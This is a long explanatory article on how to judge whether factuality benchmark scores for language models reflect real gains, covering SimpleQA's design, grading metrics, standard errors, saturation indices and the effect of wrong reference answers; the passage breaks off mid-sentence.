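# How to tell whether a factuality benchmark measures real improvement in language models

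## What a factuality evaluation measures and how it is scored

A factuality benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model states facts correctly. It consists of a fixed set of questions or writing tasks, a rule for marking the responses, and a formula that turns the marks into a score. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text whether or not it is true, and researchers call the plausible falsehoods in it hallucinations. When developers release a new model, they often publish its benchmark scores and present a higher score as evidence that the model gets more facts right. The strength of that evidence depends on what the model had to do to earn the score and how the formula combined the marks.

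### Four tasks with one name

Researchers use the word "factuality" for at least four tasks, as Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimpleQA Verified*, their paper on a cleaned-up version of the popular SimpleQA benchmark.

Some factuality evaluations test recall, which means the model answers from what it learned in training, without a search engine or documents. This is called parametric factuality because the knowledge has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from Google, gives the example "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song", to which the answer is Tommy Morgan.

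In a search task, the model can query the web. For one question from the same suite, it must name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (the answer is *Grave of the Vampire*). The model has to identify the creator, find the films he wrote and compare their dates. A wrong answer may come from a bad query or a misread page, so it is weak evidence of what the model remembers.

Grounding means staying faithful to a supplied document. For instance, the model receives a text about court rulings on medical marijuana and the question "What did the first circuit conclude?" A response counts as accurate if the document supports it, so a true statement from outside the document can count as an error, and repeating the document's own mistake counts as a success. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), automated judges first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the user's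 request, then check whether the document fully supports the remaining responses. Without the first step, a model could score well by being vague. Asked to summarise why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company faced challenges, which is faithful to the financial report but unhelpful to the user.

No single reference answer (the stored answer against which a grader compares the response) could cover everything a long answer such as a biography might contain. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a different method to score several models' responses to the prompt "Tell me a bio of" some person. It splits each response into atomic facts, which are short claims with one piece of information each, and checks every claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so a response with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, scores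 75%. *It's All Training* (2026) applies the same procedure to the prompt "What do you know about Scipio Africanus?", and the resulting claims include that he was a Roman general, that he was a Roman statesman and that he lived from 236 to 183 BCE. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong nationality. Omissions don't lower the score, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts.

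These differences show up in the results. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 beat Claude 4.5 Opus on recall, 51.5% to 30.6%, but lost to it on search, 64.6% to 73.2%. Comparing one model's recall and search scores would mean little because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, but a reversal in the order of two models is harder to explain by difficulty alone. Scores on different tasks can also move in opposite directions between versions of a model. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the recall score rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, while the grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%, with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals for the two grounding scores. Google's model apparently became more factual on recall but less so on grounding, so whether it improved depends on the task.

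### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, became an industry standard for measuring recall. It contains 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was created.

OpenAI had human annotators write questions and answers and link to a page that supported each answer. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and it had to be answerable with knowledge available at the end of 2023. To select for difficulty, the annotator looked at responses from four OpenAI models, which for most of the project were all versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one response was wrong. A question could therefore stay in the set even if three of the four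 models answered it correctly. The finished set was still difficult. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used in the selection, got 28.9%. Wei and colleagues took the Claude results as a sign that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's own models.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI discarded a question if the two answers disagreed, or if the second trainer thought the answer was disputable or might change. The two trainers' sources also had to come from at least two different websites. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the remaining questions were still faulty.

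Requiring a single short answer makes grading much easier. The question of where Barack and Michelle Obama met can be answered correctly with either "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so a grader with only one of them on file will mark some correct answers wrong. Asking which city they met in removes the problem. The grader then only has to check whether the response contains the reference answer and whether anything in it conflicts with that answer, which requires no knowledge of the subject. Long responses are much harder to grade. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they had to break sentences up before checking them, and human checking cost them about $4 per biography.

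### From grades to scores

SimpleQA uses a language model to assign one of three grades to each answer from the model being tested. An example question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

- **Correct:** the response contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Wout Weghorst" will do, and so will a longer sentence that adds the minutes of his goals.
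- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect.
- **Not attempted:** the response neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. "I don't know" is the plain case, and declining in this way is abstention.

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions. Accuracy when attempted is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model answered, correctly or incorrectly. Either metric is easy to game when used alone. A wrong answer lowers accuracy no more than a skipped question does, so a model loses nothing by guessing at everything. Accuracy when attempted ignores skipped questions, so a model that answers only one question in a thousand, correctly, scores 100%.

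The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean: twice their product, divided by their sum. A harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two ingredients than an ordinary average does, so the model with one right answer in a thousand ends up near zero. For *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* unattempted questions, the formula reduces to

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

Real figures for a calculation come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Out of every 100 SimpleQA questions, the model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 correctly and 26 incorrectly, and abstained on 52. Its accuracy is 22%. It attempted 48 questions, so its accuracy when attempted is 22/48, or 45.8%. Its F1 is 44 / (44 + 52 + 52) = 44/148, or 29.7%. The older o4-mini almost never abstained:

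| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 75 |
| Not attempted | 52 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 45.8% | 24.2% |
| F1 | 29.7% | 24.1% |
| Correct minus incorrect | −4 | −51 |

The o4-mini model scores slightly higher on accuracy but worse on every other measure in the table, and it produced nearly three times as many false answers.

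F1 still rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues note that a guess always raises the expected score when the model has a better than even chance of being right, but the actual threshold is lower. With *N* questions, *a* attempts and *c* correct answers, F1 equals 2*c* / (*N* + *a*). One more guess with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected F1 whenever *p* exceeds half the current F1. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that threshold is about 15%. A guess with a one-in-six chance of being right would therefore help its score, on average, even though such guesses produce five wrong answers for every correct one.

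The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a nine-point penalty, a model scores above zero only if it correctly answers more than 90% of the questions it attempts. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that publishes comparisons of models, uses a one-point penalty on its own benchmark, AA-Omniscience, which is equivalent to the scoring in the last row of the table. The size of the penalty depends on a judgment about how bad a false answer is.

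Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of incorrect answers plus abstentions. OpenAI uses the same term for the share of all questions that the model got wrong. For o4-mini, the rate is 75% by OpenAI's definition and 99% by Artificial Analysis'. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 4% and abstained on the rest, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions it answered correctly.

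### Reliability and validity

Two terms from psychological testing help describe what can go wrong with any of these scores. A test is reliable if its results are repeatable and little affected by error, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers often call validity "construct validity", which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest.

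A test can give repeatable scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. Haas and colleagues report that models perform almost perfectly on their recall questions when allowed to use search tools. A score close to 100% will hardly change from one run to the next, but it doesn't measure recall, because the model looked up the answers. The same questions do measure recall when the model has no tools. A recall test with only ten excellent questions has the opposite problem. It measures the right thing, but its score is imprecise. A model that can answer half of all such questions will get anywhere from three to seven right on about nine tries in ten.

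Benchmark designers have often neglected construct validity and statistical testing. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, covering a range of abilities. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review may miss benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so its figures describe academic practice better than industry practice.

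### The argument from a higher score

Suppose a company's new model scores 55% on a recall benchmark where the old one scored 50%, and the company concludes that factuality has improved. That conclusion depends on five premises that companies rarely state in their announcements.

1. **The test can register a gain of this size.** There must be enough questions to tell five points from luck, and enough room between the old score and the highest score attainable.
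2. **The reference answers are right.** Where the stored answer is false, the benchmark penalises a model that states the truth and rewards one that repeats the error.
3. **The grading is right.** The grader has to recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, and a wrong one inside a confident paragraph.
4. **The gain has no other cause.** The new model may have had a search tool. Its training data may have contained the test questions, which is called contamination. Or it may simply guess where the old model abstained, and accuracy alone would not reveal this.
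5. **The questions represent the facts that matter.** A model may improve on obscure dates and not on whatever its users ask about.

Bean and colleagues touch on all five in recommending that designers report uncertainty, verify the quality of every item, validate automated processing of responses, test for contamination and sample questions representatively.

The last premise, that skill at short answers carries over to long ones, is the most open to doubt given SimpleQA's design. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) calls this "an open research question". Min and colleagues give some reason for doubt, at least for the models of 2023. In the biographies they checked, errors became more frequent toward the end of the text, probably in part because early mistakes led to later ones. A one-line answer is too short for this to happen.

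We can infer from the score that a model has improved only if all five premises are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all five would be true only 59% of the time. In practice they are not independent, since a careless designer is likely to be careless more than once, so the figure only illustrates how quickly small doubts add up. The model may still have improved even if a premise is false. Wrong reference answers, for example, can hide a real gain as well as create the appearance of one.

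## Difficulty, ceiling effects and the smallest gain a test can detect

Whether a test can detect a five-point gain depends on how many questions it has and how hard they are for the models being compared.

### Hard tests that separate nobody

The difficulty of a question is the share of models that get it wrong, so it depends on which models are tested. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest achievable score, which can be below 100% if some reference answers are wrong. Scores bunch together near the top when several models get nearly everything right (a ceiling effect) and near the bottom when they get almost nothing right (a floor effect). Both effects reduce a test's discriminative power, its ability to separate models that truly differ.

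A test can leave plenty of room for higher scores and still fail to distinguish between models. In the extreme case, the test is so hard that every model scores zero. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from LiveBench, a general benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions. The five best models scored about 79%, all within 1.1 points of each other, so their ranking meant very little even though scores could still rise by about 20 points.

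Making a test harder doesn't necessarily make it better at distinguishing models. After Haas and colleagues removed the faulty questions from SimpleQA Verified, the benchmark was easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 58.4%. To restore headroom, they discarded 73 questions that three leading models had all answered correctly, which left 1,000. Gemini's F1 fell to 55.6%, roughly what one would expect if Gemini had also answered all 73 correctly. Removing a question that two models both answer correctly lowers both scores but doesn't change the difference in how many questions they get right.

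At the bottom of the same ranking, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite tie at 10.2% accuracy, although Flash Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

### The same improvement at 50% and at 95%

Percentage points are a poor measure of improvement near either end of the scale, because a model at 95% has only five points left to gain. Log-odds avoid this problem. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A score of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 95% to about 2.94. Adding 0.3 to a model's log-odds multiplies its odds by about 1.35, whatever its starting score.

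Suppose that log-odds measure ability, all questions are equally hard, and a model's log-odds of answering correctly rise by 0.3. The table gives the resulting scores on a 1,000-question test.

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 57.4% | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 96.2% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The standard error in the last column is the typical size of the chance variation. A score *s* on *n* questions, each marked right or wrong, has a standard error of

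SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*).

For a score of 50% on 1,000 questions, that is 1.6 points. A difference between two scores contains the chance variation of both. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

or 2.2 points for the model that goes from 50% to 57.4%. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good models will differ by that much only about once in 20 comparisons.

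The standard error of the difference also shrinks near the ceiling, to 0.9 points for the model that starts at 95%. But the gain shrinks faster, so it is only 1.4 standard errors, and a test with 1,000 questions would miss it nearly three times in four. Detecting it as reliably as the gain from 50% would take about 6,000 questions. Yet the model now makes a quarter fewer errors, which its users might well notice.

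Using log-odds is an assumption, and real questions vary in difficulty. A test with both easy and hard questions has a flatter curve in the middle and a wider useful range. The ceiling effect remains, because a question that both the old and the new model are sure to answer correctly does not help measure the change.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

These formulas are old and simple, but developers often publish scores without applying them. Miller (2024) explains how to apply them to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error then describes how much the score would vary with a new set of questions from the same pool, but not how well the pool represents the facts that people ask about. For example, SimpleQA's annotators picked questions that GPT-4 models got wrong,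 and error bars don't correct for that selection.

On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 55.3% and OpenAI's o3 has 51.6%. The standard error is about 1.6 points for each score and 2.2 points for the difference between them. The difference would have to exceed 1.96 × 2.2, or about 4.4 points, to be statistically significant. On this calculation, Gemini's 3.7-point lead could be due to chance.

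The calculation wastes information, because the two models answered the same questions. If Gemini happened to face an easy set, so did o3. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models' marks on each question, which is +1 if only Gemini was right, −1 if only o3 was right, and 0 if they did equally well. The average of these differences is the gap *D*. If the models get different marks on a share *d* of the questions, the standard error of the gap is

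paired SE = √((*d* − *D*²) / *n*).

Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between their scores, so the comparison is like a series of coin tosses, one for each of these disagreements. Suppose Gemini and o3 disagree on 20% of the questions. Since Gemini leads by 37 questions, it was right on about 119 of the disagreements and o3 on about 82. The standard error is 1.4 points and the margin is 2.8, so the gap of 3.7 points is significant. If they disagree on 40%, the split is more even, at about 219 to 182, and the margin rises to 3.9 points, so the gap is not significant.

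Gemini's lead is significant if the two models disagree on fewer than about 36% of the questions. If their successes were independent, they would disagree on about half. Miller expects even unrelated models to agree more often than that, since they tend to find the same questions hard, and he calls the resulting gain in precision "free". But the results table in Haas and colleagues gives only each model's totals, so it doesn't show whether Gemini's lead is significant. They tested whether each model's score differed between the original SimpleQA and the cleaned version, but the table contains no such test between models. Second place is even less secure, because GPT-5 beats o3 by 0.4 points on F1 but loses to it by 0.7 on accuracy.

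The result on the full SimpleQA looks more decisive, because Gemini led o3 by 5.1 points of F1 and the unpaired margin with 4,326 questions is about 2.1 points. F1 is almost the same as accuracy for these two models because they attempt nearly every question. Haas and colleagues removed bad questions when they cut the set to 1,000, but the smaller set doubled the unpaired margin.

### Questions that come in groups

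The margin of 2.1 points assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. In DROP, a reading test, several questions refer to the same passage. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage or problem will probably get several related questions wrong, so these questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

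Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between questions in the same group. If results within a group are uncorrelated, the term is zero and the ordinary formula applies. If a model always gets either all or none of a group's questions right, the group counts as a single question. Using results from Anthropic's models, he found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

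Groups of related questions can matter in a benchmark of separate facts too. SimpleQA has 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. If a model knew either all or none of them, the standard error of its score would be about twice what the simple formula gives.

### Variation from one run to the next

A model may give different answers to the same question because it generates text partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources.

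Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% to 100%. Two-thirds of the variance in its score then comes from the randomness of its answers, and one-third from the choice of questions. Averaging the scores of two answers to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

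A model's temperature controls the randomness of its answers. Setting it to zero instead makes the score nearly the same on each run, but doesn't make it a more precise estimate of ability. The model will now always be right on a question it would have answered correctly 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it would have answered correctly 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, which exactly cancels the benefit of removing the randomness between runs. It can also change the expected score. In a second example, where the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one-third to certainty, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75% without any improvement in the model.

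Pairing removes the variation in difficulty that both models share, and repetition reduces the randomness they don't share, so the two work well together. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions, and paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller. The benefit is greatest where prediction noise is larger than data noise.

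### The smallest gain worth looking for

A significance test checks whether an observed gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Somebody planning an evaluation needs to know how large a real gain must be for the test to detect it most of the time. This minimum detectable effect is commonly defined as the gain that the test would find significant in 80% of attempts, which is about 2.8 standard errors. On SimpleQA Verified, it is about 4.0 points for two models that disagree on 20% of the questions and about 5.6 points for two that disagree on 40%.

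A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. If Gemini's true lead over o3 were 3.7 points and the two models disagreed on 40% of the questions, repeating the test with new questions would fail to detect the lead more than half the time.

Miller calculates that finding a true difference of three points with 80% probability takes about 969 questions, and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. He assumes a variance of 1/9 in the differences between the models' scores, which corresponds to a correlation of one-third. The correlation of 0.5 that he specifies would give a variance of 1/12, and about 727 questions. More importantly, he assumes that prediction noise is zero, which is possible only if the evaluator can read off the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. With one sampled answer per question, his formula and the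 variance of 1/9 give nearly 3,900 questions. Sampling more answers per question can make up for some of this increase. For a test with 198 questions, Miller finds that going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Signal and noise

Adding questions reduces the standard error, but this helps much only if the questions separate the models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines both how well benchmarks separate models and how noisy their scores are. Developers often train several small models on different data, then use the best data to train a large, expensive model. This works if a benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as it would rank large models trained on the same data. A benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of model pairs that it ranks in the same order at both sizes.

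Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much a single model's score varies near the end of training, measured as the standard deviation across the last few saved versions, again divided by the average. For one model with a billion parameters, the score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 versions, so stopping training slightly earlier could have noticeably changed the reported result.

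They then used models with up to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 datasets, to predict the ranking of models with a billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. A benchmark can mislead if its scores are widely spread but unstable, and it is of little use if every model gets the same score, however stable that score is.

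A bigger test was not always better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, 16 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole exam and gave better decisions. This doesn't contradict Miller's formulas, which assume that additional questions separate models as well as the existing ones do. Bad questions are one possible reason for the difference. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 of the subjects, and ten of those 20 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is only weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

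These results concern small open models and decisions made during development. A ratio that helps developers choose training data may not indicate which of two commercial chatbots is more factually accurate.

### How the older question sets lost their use

TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions from 2017, does well in Heineman and colleagues' study, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.9 for billion-parameter models, against 9.8 for MMLU. Yet Haas and colleagues describe it as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. They say the same of two other older tests, Natural Questions (2019), which consists of real Google search queries, and TruthfulQA (2022), whose questions cover topics on which many people hold false beliefs.

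All three were hard for the models of their time, but later models improved until the leading ones scored too close together for the results to be informative. OpenAI created SimpleQA in response, with questions about much more obscure facts. The same TriviaQA questions could still separate weaker models. Whether a test is saturated depends on which models take it, so a test can be useless for comparing flagship models and still work well for choosing a small model's training data.

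Haas and colleagues don't give scores to support their description, and it is questionable for TruthfulQA. In the leaderboard data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the scores of the five best models on TruthfulQA span 6.7 points. With 817 questions, that is about four ordinary standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. But leaderboards often leave out the newest models, so today's best models might show a narrower spread.

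### The saturation index

There is no fixed score at which a benchmark becomes saturated. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note that saturation depends on how compressed the scores of a given set of models are, and that it can happen well below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues quantify this with a saturation index, which they calculate in four steps from the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ on a benchmark with *n* questions.

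1. Replace the number of questions with a smaller "effective" number, *n*ₑ = *n*^α. The exponent α is 0.5 by default, so *n*ₑ is the square root of *n*. Each score's standard error is then √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*ₑ).
2. Combine the two standard errors into that of the difference: SE = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*n*ₑ + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*n*ₑ).
3. Divide the gap by it: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
4. Calculate the index: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

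If the top five have identical scores, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 "very low", values from 0.01 "low", from 0.3 "moderate", from 0.7 "high" and from 0.9 "very high".

For a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a top score of 96% and a fifth-highest score of 94%, the effective number of questions is 31.6 and the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points. The two-point gap gives *R* = 0.37 and an index of about 0.88, which is high. If the exponent is 1 instead, all 1,000 questions count. The standard error drops to 0.97 points, *R* rises to 2.05, and the index falls to about 0.01.

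### What the index found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, including SimpleQA. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. In a regression on many benchmark properties, age and test set size predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets were more saturated.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, so age may explain some of the difference. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, so expert authorship may be a real advantage.

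The finding about size follows partly from the formula, since a larger *n* reduces the standard error and therefore the index. With the same scores of 96% and 94%, a benchmark with 10,000 questions would have an index of 0.66 instead of 0.88 and would no longer count as saturated. Larger tests do have finer resolution, but a survey of 60 benchmarks isn't needed to show this.

Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out the benefit many people expect from preventing developers from training on the questions. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated about one time in 16. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, a simple count would not have reached the usual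 one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance.

### How much depends on the exponent

Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to dominate. When they tried an exponent of 1, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. They report that most of the rest moved to a neighbouring category.

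Going from 0.5 to 1 is equivalent to raising the index to the power √*n*, so one can recalculate the index for the five benchmarks presented in detail.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index, exponent 0.5 | Index, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
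| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Changing a parameter that the researchers chose for convenience moves Math-500 from very high saturation to low, and LiveCodeBench from high to very low. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 therefore depends heavily on that parameter.

Ordinary sampling theory implies an exponent of 1 for independent questions, and related questions lower it. Miller's clustered standard errors correspond to exponents of about 0.76 for DROP, 0.84 for MGSM and 0.98 for RACE-H. This is only three benchmarks, but all three exponents are well above the default of 0.5, which suggests that the default makes tests look less precise than they are. Under the study's criterion for statistical similarity (a gap below 1.96 standard errors), the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam would count as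 indistinguishable even though 11.4 points separate them.

Changing the exponent to 1 wouldn't be enough to fix the index, because the categories would also need new boundaries. The best and fifth-best scores of five equally good models will still differ by chance. With an exponent of 1 and independent samples, the typical difference would produce an index of about 0.07, so the five models would appear to show low saturation. For now, the index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

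### A ceiling made of the best score so far

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which better models may overcome. But nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so they use the best observed score instead. The second condition then has no effect, because the best score always equals itself and the formula has no term for the distance to 100% or any other limit. This is why LiveBench has the highest saturation index in the table with a best score of only about 79%, although the researchers regard it as stagnation.

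The same problem affects benchmarks with high scores. Suppose the best model gets 96% on a test with 1,000 questions, and the next four score almost as high. The 40 questions the best model got wrong may have correct reference answers that none of the models know, which leaves room for improvement. But the index would be the same if those reference answers were false and the model had already answered every valid question correctly.

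*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) offers another explanation for such plateaus. Majumdar applied the index to different types of task and found that Natural Questions was highly saturated although its best score was well short of perfect, while SimpleQA had higher scores and less saturation. He attributes this to ambiguity, because no model can reliably give the expected answer if the question doesn't contain enough information to determine it. That is plausible for search queries, which people type in a hurry. But false reference answers would produce the same pattern, as would a gap in knowledge shared by all the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues mention that in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI discovered this by examining the failed tasks and could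 not have learned it from the scores alone.

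## What wrong reference answers do to a score

Besides lowering the highest achievable score, faulty questions can put two models in the wrong order.

### Types of fault

Some reference answers are false. DROP, the reading test, has a question about how many days a trade fair lasted, based on a passage that gives its dates as 17 to 22 November 2015. The reference answer is 5, but the correct answer is 6. HotpotQA, whose questions combine information from two Wikipedia articles, has a question about which river a large African bovine bathes in, and the reference answer is "Buffalo". Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found both errors while checking 15 benchmarks.

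Other questions have more than one right answer. When Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA, they found a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, which happened in both 2014 and 2015. A model that gives both years may lose the point for contradicting the reference answer, so it can score lower than a model that knows of only one.

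Reputable sources can also conflict. Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, so the reference answer depends on which site the question writer read.

A reference answer that was once right can go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of asking who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*. The answer may change with each new season, so the question writers had to specify the season. Cheng and colleagues similarly require a question about the US president in their recall test to specify a year, such as 1995.

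Numerical reference answers are prone to false precision. SimpleQA's reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578. One model answered 2,111,532, only 46 fewer, which was incorrect under the original grading rules. Haas and colleagues replaced such figures with ranges. They still require an exact match for small counts, but generally allow a margin of about 1% for quantities up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. The accepted range for the castle question is now 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a model can get it right with a decent guess. They also found date questions that asked only for a month and year but had a full date as the reference answer, and others where the reference answer was not specific enough.

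### The arithmetic of label noise

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's questions are faulty in any of these ways. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of sound questions that it answers correctly, and let *m* be the chance that its answer to a faulty question matches the reference answer. If the grader makes no mistakes, the sound questions contribute *a*(1 − *e*) to the score and the faulty ones contribute *e*·*m*:

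observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e*·*m*.

OpenAI estimates that *e* = 3% for SimpleQA. If a model never matches a faulty reference answer (*m* = 0), it can score at most 97%, even if it knows every fact. The table shows what happens below that ceiling on a test with 10,000 questions, 300 of which have faulty reference answers.

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Marked errors | Real errors | Share of marked errors due to faulty questions |
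|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53.4% | 4,665 | 4,365 | 6% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 785 | 485 | 38% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 397 | 97 | 76% |

Each row has the same number of faulty questions, but they make up a larger share of the marked errors for better models. As models improve, a fault rate that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can account for most of the marked errors a few years later.

Label noise also makes a good model's reduction in errors look smaller than it is. Going from 95% to 99% true accuracy eliminates four-fifths of the errors on sound questions, but the marked errors on the test in the table fall by only about half. The gain in percentage points is almost unaffected (3.9 instead of 4), so a developer gives a more accurate picture of the improvement by reporting points than by reporting the reduction in errors.

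In practice *m* is not zero, because a model can guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question or pick the expected one of two right answers. Figures from Haas and colleagues allow a rough estimate of *m* for Gemini 2.5 Pro. From a set of 1,218 questions, they removed 101 non-numerical ones that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and then 44 numerical ones whose sources differed by more than 5%. Gemini's F1 rose from 54.0% to 56.5%. Because its F1 is close to its accuracy, this implies that it had matched the reference answer on about 51 of the 145 removed questions, or 35%. The estimate is rough because the researchers also corrected some reference answers.

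Replacing exact numbers with ranges then raised the F1 to 58.4%, equivalent to about 20 more correct answers. In total, repairing the test raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points with no change to the model. A developer would probably be glad to announce a gain of that size for a new version.

The 145 questions are 12% of the 1,218, four times OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA. The two figures are not directly comparable because Haas and colleagues used different criteria and had deliberately kept hard questions, which are more likely to be faulty. But if 12% of a test's questions are faulty, a model that knows every fact and matches the reference answers to 35% of the faulty questions would score only 92%.

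### How label noise can reverse a ranking

For two models taking the same test, the formula gives

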